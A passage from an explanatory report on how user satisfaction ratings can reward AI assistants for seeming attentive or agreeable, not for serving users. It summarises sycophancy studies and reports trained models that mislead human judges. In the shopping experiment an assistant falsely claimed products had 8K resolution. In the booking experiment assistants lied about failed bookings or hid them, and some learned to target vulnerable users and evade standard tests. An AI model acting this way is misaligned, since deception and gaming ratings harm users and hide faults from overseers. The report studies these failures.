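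This is partly good news for questionnaires, because users distinguished between feeling supported and learning something useful. If a general impression had shaped all their ratings, as in the halo effect, the affirming version would have scored higher on everything. Developers may therefore learn more from separate questions than from a single overall score.

In the third study, of 592 people, those who had talked to the affirming version expected afterward that it would take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same situation. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

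In the fifth study, 500 participants each had a short conversation with the affirming, neutral and challenging versions, in random order and without being told which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the affirming version, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to explain that their choice "understood me best", and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to call their choice the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

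In this study, people's reasons for choosing were much the same as the reasons for high ratings in the second study, though some developers may trust a choice like this more than a rating because it looks like real behavior. Each conversation also lasted only three turns, so participants had little chance to find out whether any of the advice was good.

### Three weeks without a memory

The fourth study is the most informative about learning because the assistant could not remember anyone. The researchers erased the chat history after each conversation. For three weeks, 1,364 people used one of the three versions or, in a control group, none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be doing something unwise, so that agreeing with the user could harm them.

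Users of the affirming version consistently felt more understood than other users, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to follow the advice. The higher helpfulness ratings are surprising because affirmation had not raised ratings for informational support in the second study. "Helpful" is a vaguer term than "informational support", and people may have used it to describe a conversation that made them feel better.

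Over the three weeks, users of both the affirming and the neutral versions came to feel slightly more understood, and the increase was larger for the affirming one. No other rating of the conversations rose. The assistant began every conversation with no information about the user, so users did not feel more understood because it had learned about them over time. A developer who saw the same trend in an ordinary product would be tempted to take it as proof of such learning.

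The assistant may still have understood people better in the later conversations because they had learned to explain themselves more clearly. About 16 percent of those with an assistant did not complete all 12 conversations, and people who felt misunderstood may have been more likely to drop out. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between versions, but dropout could still have affected the trend within each version. Or people may have got used to the assistant, as may have happened in Honeycutt and colleagues' textbook experiments, where a system seemed to improve while its accuracy stayed the same. Whatever the cause, the assistant had not built up any knowledge of its users.

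Feeling understood by the assistant did not bring the benefits that psychologists associate with feeling understood by other people. Compared with the neutral group, users of the affirming version did not become more intellectually humble or feel more understood by the people in their lives. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.7 in the neutral group.

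They also became almost as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, and in a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for more than half of this difference. That analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers chose which assistant people used but could not control how understood they felt.

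The studies also do not show exactly what made people feel understood. The affirming version agreed with its users, while the neutral version did not even validate their feelings. No version validated a user's feelings, for example by writing "That sounds exhausting," and then disagreed with the user's plan. Some of the difference may therefore come from being listened to and some from being agreed with.

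### From feeling understood to being understood

Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it has heard, not whether it can continue the conversation. If someone says that he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands might infer that he is widowed or divorced, or ask whether he is confused.

Suppose the traveller tells the trip-planning assistant that she is bringing her mother, who walks with a stick. An assistant that takes this into account should stop proposing six-minute connections, even though she never mentioned connections. Another assistant might reply, "How lovely that you're travelling together! I'll keep your mother in mind," and propose the same trips as before. The traveller could easily feel more understood by the second assistant, at least until she looks closely at the timetable.

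If "it understood me" has discriminant validity, her rating should depend on whether the assistant draws such conclusions, not on its manner. The experiments on labels and affirmation, along with a study of timing, suggest that other things also affect ratings of understanding. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a chatbot paused at suitable moments instead of always replying at the same speed. When people discussed their careers with it, they rated its listening at 5.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for the ordinary version. Some took the pauses as a sign that it was thinking seriously about their problem. The pauses did not affect trust based on competence and accuracy, so people did not think the chatbot was better at everything.

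Feeling understood may still be related to being understood. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI was both better at judging emotions and better at making people feel heard, as we would expect if people feel heard partly because they have been understood. But a comparison of group averages can't show whether the people whose emotions the AI judged best also felt most understood. The public dataset contains both measures for each person, so researchers could check. A strong correlation among people who saw the same label would be a good reason to take such ratings more seriously.

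The word "understood" is also ambiguous. The Association for Psychological Science notes in its overview *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that AI is forcing psychologists to clarify whether empathy means understanding, sharing an emotion, compassion, validation or helping someone feel heard. A user who gives a 7 for "it understood me" may mean any of these, while the developer is probably thinking of the learned objective.

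### Is being heard part of what users want?

So far, this report has treated the feeling of being heard as a source of error. One could object that people want to be heard, so a system that listens well serves the intended objective and deserves a higher score.

In some conversations, feeling heard is clearly part of what the user wants. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how people perceive empathy in chatbots, describes a participant who talked about the harm a boss was doing and rated the reply "Very poor" because the chatbot was "jumping to solutions right away". The solutions may have been sensible, but this participant wanted a response to the feelings first, and the low rating correctly reflected that it was missing. Another participant praised a chatbot for acknowledging a worry before offering advice. Removing these reactions from the scores would remove information about what the users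 wanted.

The reply is less convincing if people value the feeling only because they believe something false. A bereaved person may know that a chatbot has no feelings and still find comfort in describing a loss to it. But the traveller enjoyed being asked about her preferences because she assumed her answers would affect the trip. If she found out that the assistant had ignored them, she would probably feel foolish for having answered. Her enjoyment therefore counts towards her intended objective only if it would last after she found this out.

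Some evidence suggests that people care whether a human or an AI makes them feel heard. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people rate an AI's empathic replies more highly but choose a human when they can. This might be a prejudice against machines, or people might want somebody to have actually listened, which a rating of the reply's quality would not capture. In Ibrahim and colleagues' first study, people also considered emotional support less important from an AI than from a person.

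Even when being heard is part of the objective, the score may give it too much weight. Suppose that the traveller, on reflection, would judge an assistant 90 percent by the trip and 10 percent by the conversation. On the evening she books, with the conversation fresh in her mind and the journey two weeks away, her score depends 60 percent on the trip and 40 percent on the conversation. One assistant is curt but good at planning, and earns a 6 for the trip and a 4 for the conversation. A charming one earns a 5 and a 7. By her considered standard, they are worth

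curt: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8

charming: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2.

Her scores reverse the order:

curt: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2

charming: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8.

With these numbers, the charming assistant wins whenever the conversation counts for more than a quarter of the total. The reply is therefore strongest when users come mostly for the conversation, as someone lonely or upset may, and weakest for systems such as trip planners, which people use mainly to get something else.

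Even an assistant that satisfies the traveller's wish to be heard may not know whether she would pay €40 to avoid two changes.

Listening could still help the assistant learn what people want. People who feel heard may reveal more about themselves, and an assistant that uses this information should get better at predicting their choices. But feeling heard might also lead people to stop explaining too soon. In Ibrahim and colleagues' third study, people who had talked to the affirming version were more likely to feel that they had discussed their situation enough. For example, a traveller who already feels fully understood has little reason to mention that her mother can't manage stairs.

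## How does telling users what they want to hear change the score?

An assistant can listen carefully to the traveller and still tell her that her plan is bad, but it will often score higher if it agrees with her. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose the traveller says six minutes is plenty of time to change trains at a large station. If the assistant praises her efficient planning and books the connection, she may be happier with the assistant that evening than if it had warned her.

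Sycophancy is a confound because it can raise the satisfaction score even when the system's objective is no better. A user's expectations and politeness can also raise the score, even if the assistant has no information about her. But sycophancy works better the more information the assistant has about her, because it depends on predicting what she wants to hear.

Suppose she is choosing between two trips. On informed reflection, she would give the direct trip a 6 and the cheap trip with the short connection a 5. But she is leaning towards the cheap one, and on the evening she books, she adds 1.5 points to the score of an assistant that recommends the trip she already favors. An honest assistant recommends the direct trip and gets a 6. A sycophantic assistant recommends whichever trip it predicts she favors. If its prediction is right half the time, its average score is

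0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.25.

If it learns enough about her to be right 90 percent of the time, the average rises to

0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.45.

However, the value of the system's recommendations falls from 5.5 to 5.1 by her considered standard. The system now has more accurate beliefs about her, but it learned to match her current opinion, so the added accuracy leads it to recommend worse trips.

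Something similar may happen in real systems. Developers let some chatbots store details about users to help the chatbots understand them. According to Penn State, research by its own staff and colleagues at MIT found that this feature can make a chatbot more likely to agree with a user or mirror their views during long conversations.

### From preference data to conversations

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided early evidence that human preference data can favor agreement. According to a summary in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on agreeable chatbots, both people and reward models tended to choose replies that matched the user's opinion, and they sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic reply over a correct one. Optimizing replies to score well on a reward model sometimes made them less accurate.

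These results concern choices between written replies. Later researchers let people talk to agreeable chatbots and measured what they believed or did afterwards. Naveed and Fain (2026) cite two of these studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Rathje and colleagues found that political conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could prevent people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Researchers also began to study advice on personal matters, where a chatbot can flatter someone without stating anything false. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues studied an affirming assistant that made people feel understood.

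### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known experiments on such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 language models, which on average endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

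Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts, without knowing the forum's verdict, and read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how many points higher or lower participants' answers were with the affirming version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

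| Question | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good was the reply? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you use it again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Are you willing to repair the relationship? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the affirming version's quality 9 to 15 percent higher and trusted it more. When they wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. People therefore gave higher ratings to advice that made them less likely to make up with someone. In the first two experiments, the forum would also have considered this advice wrong.

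The first experiment helps separate the effects of agreement and friendliness. Half of the replies had a warm, human style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Style did not significantly affect quality ratings or people's willingness to return, although it had some influence on how moral they considered the AI. Removing friendly phrases from a sycophantic assistant might therefore leave most of the bias in place.

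Asking users whether the assistant was biased might not help either, because people who believe their opinion is correct see agreement as good judgment. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the affirming versions as "objective", "fair" or "honest". PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes similar experiments on political issues, in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased.

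The third experiment compared two extremes, however. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the affirming chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither assessed what the user had actually done, so the disapproving chatbot must have condemned some people who had behaved well, and they had good reason to give it a low rating. The researchers did not include a neutral version, partly because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

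### An assistant that puts accuracy first

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini, set up with different instructions. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and keep to its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version was told to look for reasons the user might be right and to raise problems gently. The strongly sycophantic version was told to agree with the user even when that made its answers less accurate. The default version received no instructions about its manner.

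The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four were about equally accurate. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for a different one. The table shows each version's accuracy in both tests. The last column, from a separate study with human users, shows how much more satisfied each version's users were than users of the accuracy-first version, on a five-point scale.

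| Version | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | n/a |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

For the satisfaction ratings, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The average satisfaction score was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the default. People also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (3.73 compared with 4.26) and found it less respectful than all the others, although it was instructed to be respectful.

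Adding sycophancy to the default did not raise satisfaction. Both sycophantic versions scored slightly lower, by margins small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that the default was already agreeable. In a test with two possible answers, the default matched the user's stated view 72 percent of the time and the accuracy-first version 55 percent. A neutral model would match it half the time.

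A developer could easily miss this bias by comparing the default only with a more sycophantic version. The scores would be about the same, so the developer might conclude that agreement has no effect on satisfaction. The effect appears only in a comparison with a less agreeable version. Agreement may therefore already raise an ordinary product's score, even if nobody intended to make the product sycophantic.

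All four versions changed people's opinions about equally often. However, people became less confident in their opinion in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4 percent with the default. The evidence that the four versions differed in how often confidence fell was borderline. Losing confidence can be useful when someone has overlooked a good objection, but it may also be unpleasant enough to lower the rating.

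In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They drafted alone, asked one of the four versions for feedback at least twice, and then revised. A separate language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback. Emails improved by 0.34 points on average with the accuracy-first version, 0.29 with the default and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic version. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. The accuracy-first version led people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default.

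This result is weak support for satisfaction scores. Users may have been right not to prefer the accuracy-first version if it did not help people write better emails, but the scores came from the discussions, not the emails, and the emails were probably too easy for the quality of the feedback to matter much. The trip planner's advice about a six-minute connection could make far more difference than advice on a complaint about headphones.

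The study also does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures came from tests that the participants never saw, and the topics they discussed had no agreed answer. The instructions also changed both how often the assistant agreed and how it expressed itself, so Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or its tone. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral replies, warmth made little difference to ratings, which suggests that tone is not the whole explanation.

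### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

People may recognize the value of a challenge and still enjoy it less. Hall and Hart tested this in *Does AI encourage lax thinking* (*Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026). According to Lee, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them. They discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary popular chatbot.

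People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that default behavior is already agreeable.

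A developer who asked "Did you enjoy the conversation?" would therefore choose a different chatbot than a developer who asked "How much did you learn?". The second question measures how much people think they learned, and they may overestimate how much an argument has taught them. The longer messages depend less on people's opinions of the chatbot, but people may also write more because they feel misunderstood and want to defend themselves. As Lee points out, the experiment did not show that the challenged participants made better decisions, and it covered only one conversation on one kind of topic.

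Reducing sycophancy may be easier than getting users to reward the change. Lee describes a test in which researchers at Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusions. Replies that affirmed a delusion fell by 73.8 percent when the researchers told the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user. But Hall and Hart's results suggest that a developer who judged this change by how much users liked the conversations could conclude that it made the models worse.

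### When flattery is too obvious

More agreement does not always lead to better ratings. For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to people in conflicts at work or in their personal lives, using five levels of agreement. The first level criticized the person's view, the second was neutral, the third offered polite, limited support, the fourth strongly praised the person and took their side, and the fifth glorified their view. About 1,000 participants read a series of conflicts and replies, then rated each reply.

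Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell at the two most flattering levels, most clearly for conflicts at work. Warmth usually followed a similar pattern, but for conflicts over personal relationships it rose again at the most flattering level. People may see extravagant praise as supportive when their feelings are hurt, but as a sign of poor judgment when they want help with a decision at work.

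Yu and Rau did not measure satisfaction, so a satisfaction score might not fall at the same point. The questionnaire may also have made participants more critical, because they had to say whether the AI seemed to be "siding with me just to please me". That question could have alerted them to flattery they would otherwise have missed, and a trip planner's rating form would not include one like it.

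Still, the results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a reply that condemns someone can score lower than one that endorses them even if a reply in between scores highest. The results also suggest another possible reason why additional sycophancy did not help in Naveed and Fain's study, which is that the default may already have been near the most popular level of agreement.

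Some users notice flattery and dislike it, as many did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Replies that opened by praising their question irritated many people. They recognized stock phrases such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect", and some wanted the chatbot to just answer.

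Other users tested whether the chatbot was just agreeing with them. One, who was founding a company, deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Some pretended to be a different person, asked the same question in different ways or compared the answers with those of other chatbots. These tests are much better evidence than a general feeling that the chatbot is honest, because they show whether its opinion changes when it should. The traveller could test it by suggesting a connection that she knows is impossible. But she would have to be suspicious already, and most people asking for a rail itinerary have no reason to be.

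Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so their data can't show how many users notice it. They also found people who valued the affirmation, particularly some who were isolated or dealing with trauma. One user may sincerely rate flattery low while another sincerely rates it high, and the average would hide their disagreement.

Because obvious flattery irritates users, satisfaction scores give developers some protection against the crudest sycophancy, but they may also favor forms that are harder to notice. An assistant that praises every question will annoy the traveller, but if it leaves out the direct train because she seems set on the cheap one, she will see nothing to complain about. Knowing her well would help the assistant judge how much agreement she will find believable.

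### Testing whether agreement is deserved

An assistant should agree with the traveller when she is right, so a high rating for agreement doesn't by itself indicate a problem. Yu and Rau come close to separating deserved from undeserved agreement with a questionnaire item on whether the AI would have taken the user's side even if the user had clearly behaved badly. But a user who has seen only one reply has to guess. None of the experiments above compared ratings from users who were right with ratings from users who were wrong.

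A study could do this by varying two things independently: whether the user is right and whether the assistant agrees. Suppose an assistant starts with 4 points, gains 1 if its reply is correct and gains 1.5 if it agrees with the user. The four average scores would be:

| | Assistant agrees | Assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| User is wrong | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Agreeing with the user raises the score by 2.5 points when she is right and by 0.5 when she is wrong. The average of the two increases, 1.5 points, is the bonus for agreement alone. Half the difference between them, 1.0 point, is the reward for being correct. If raters cared only about correctness, agreeing with the user when she was wrong would lower the score by as much as agreeing when she was right would raise it.

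If every user in a study were wrong, the study would show only the 0.5-point difference, which could make the bonus for agreement look small. The first two experiments by Cheng and colleagues roughly fit this case, if we accept the forum's verdicts as correct. Agreement still raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points, so on this simple model the bonus for agreement exceeded the reward for correctness by those amounts. The reward for correctness may have been close to zero, since participants did not know the verdict and may have thought the writer was right.

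Naveed and Fain used material that would suit such a study. They took 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side, and counted how often a model told both people that they were not at fault. The accuracy-first version did so in 19 percent of cases, the default in 25 percent and the strongly sycophantic version in 63 percent. Researchers could assign participants to opposite sides of each conflict, then vary whether the assistant agrees with them. This would vary whether the participant is in the right while keeping the dispute the same. The researchers would still need a defensible verdict on each dispute, perhaps from a panel that had read both accounts.

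Preferences are harder to test than facts such as timetables because a traveller can't be wrong about disliking changes of train, though she can misjudge which trip suits her preferences best. Researchers could assign participants weights for price, time and changes, as Lin and colleagues did in their flight experiment, and have them propose a trip to the assistant. The proposed trip would be the best one by those weights in half the cases, and a better one would be available in the other half. Participants playing a role have less pride at stake than people who planned their own holiday, so the study would probably underestimate how much real travellers reward agreement.

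## What happens when the system is trained on the score that judges it?

Developers often use ratings both to judge the current version of a system and to train the next one. Suppose the trip planner's makers train a new version on a year of ratings, and the average score rises from 5.8 to 6.2. The rise shows that the training made people rate the planner more highly, but not that the planner has a better idea of what they want. If part of the old score came from warmth or agreement, the training will have rewarded those too, and we can't tell from the new score how much of the rise they explain.

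Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta describe such a loop in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of the company's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 percent of its replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained new versions of the chatbot to score well on this model and on two others, for helpfulness and safety. They ran an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions at random, and counted the hearts each version received.

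| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of the dropped questions were probably routine offers of help, but a trip planner trained this way might stop asking questions it needs to ask.

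Han and colleagues had reasons to trust hearts. New users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions also correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But the correlation shows only that the reward model could predict hearts. The researchers call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to have measured satisfaction directly.

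### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. *Goodhart's law* is usually stated more generally: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen to the trip planner. Suppose its score is the sum of preference fit and pleasantness, and its makers have five days of computing time to improve it. Raising fit by f points takes 4f² days, while raising pleasantness by p points takes only p² days. Fit is more expensive because the planner has to learn about each traveller separately, whereas one friendly style pleases nearly everybody. Training that aims for the highest score will divide the time like this:

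fit: 4 × 0.5² = 1 day

pleasantness: 2² = 4 days.

The score rises by 2.5 points, say from 4.0 to 6.5, but only 0.5 points of that come from fit. If the makers had spent all five days on fit, the score would have risen by 1.1 points, to 5.1. Anyone who compared the two planners by their scores would choose the one that suits travellers less well.

Pleasantness may also reduce fit, for example if the planner stops warning people about short connections. If each extra point of pleasantness takes away half a point of fit, the highest-scoring plan is to spend two and a half days improving each. The score rises by 1.6 points, but fit doesn't change, because the gain from working on it exactly cancels the loss from added pleasantness. If fit were any harder to improve, it would fall while the score rose.

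Training on ratings can also help the user. If a planner keeps ignoring people's budgets, fixing that may be the easiest way to raise its score, and training will then mostly improve how well its plans fit people's preferences. As the easy faults disappear, the risk grows that training will raise ratings without improving fit. A developer who once checked that ratings followed preference fit therefore can't assume that they still do after more training.

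### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

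Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run without users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, they were also more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

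The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

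The A/B test failed because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, and OpenAI had just trained the model to improve those ratings. The offline tests were more independent of the training but did not measure the fault. Only the testers' impressions hinted at it, though most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI does not report how often testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved at the time. It is also unclear how much of the problem came from training on the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

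OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when the A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

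A later rating is better informed, since the traveller will know by then whether she made her connection. But long-term satisfaction is still a score, and a system could raise it by encouraging people to depend on the system. If OpenAI had measured lasting value by daily visits, the faulty update would have looked like an improvement.

### Thumbs up for conversations that can mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied what such ratings reward in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They sampled more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They then used a language model to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, call someone's partner "toxic" or write a complete message for the user to send to an ex.

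Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had happened. The share of thumbs up was again above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or made a judgment that did not reflect those values.

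The low ratings are not very surprising, because the signs of a distorted action often included regret. In a related sample, some people who had sent messages written by Claude came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory thinks the chatbot has told them the truth, so they have no reason to complain. Developers can use ratings to find harm that users recognize, but may mistake harm that users don't recognize for success.

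The study's sample may contain more problems than ordinary use, because people choose which conversations to rate. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, each severe form of potential distortion occurred less than once in a thousand. People also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different replies. They may have liked the useful parts of a conversation and put up with the rest. But the pattern was consistent across topics, so it does not simply reflect some topics getting better ratings than others.

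Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a distorting reply, such as one in which the user asks the chatbot to make a moral judgment for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The researchers then picked the reply that the reward model rated highest from progressively larger groups, which imitates progressively stronger training. If the reward model gave distorting replies higher scores, more of the picked replies would have been distorting as the groups grew.

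The share of distorting replies hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this standard reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it did not strongly favor distorting ones, despite the preference that the raw thumbs ratings suggested. But it didn't discourage them either, so training on it would probably leave them about as common as before. The language model that classified the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

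### Experiments with a known right answer

Researchers can rarely check whether a reply in a real chatbot conversation served the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks where they could check. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short computer programs. The researchers trained both with RLHF, using two different reward models for the question task. They then paid people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

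| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and attributed it to the stories, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

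In 2026, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's training code had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions could not be answered. The reward models had not seen the stories at all. When they used a newer model, supplied the full stories and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two cases, though the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

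The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They are better evidence about a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the system can raise its score only by sounding convincing, because it can hardly improve its answers and the judge can't check them. A traveller asked whether her planner "understood me" is in a similar position to the reward model that wasn't given the story, since she can't see the weights the planner has learned.

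In another experiment, the system did have the information it needed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the details of three products while the customer could not. Some assistants learned from ratings simulated customers gave right after the conversation. As training went on, these ratings rose while the customers' actual benefit fell. Other assistants learned from ratings the customers gave after seeing what would happen if they followed the advice.

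The researchers then had 200 real people each shop with one of the two kinds of assistant. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They scored the benefit as 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
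|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned products | 64% | 23% |

Most developers would see only the first row, which gives no reason to prefer either assistant. Immediate ratings had no significant correlation with benefit for the assistant trained on them, but they did for the other assistant. As Goodhart's law predicts, the ratings were less informative about the assistant that had learned to raise them.

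Liang and colleagues explain that a customer who rates an assistant immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In one example, the assistant falsely said that two products had 8K resolution. The assistant has less to gain from such a lie when customers rate it after the outcome, because it can't change a product's actual resolution. Delaying the rating worked here because each customer had one simple requirement and soon learned whether the product met it.

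### Learning which users to manipulate

Training on user feedback could also teach a system to treat different people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. After training, the assistant often told them that the booking had succeeded.

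The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A user who drops the plan never discovers the error, and the second model was worse at recognizing this behavior as harmful.

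In another task, simulated users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 percent rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others good advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

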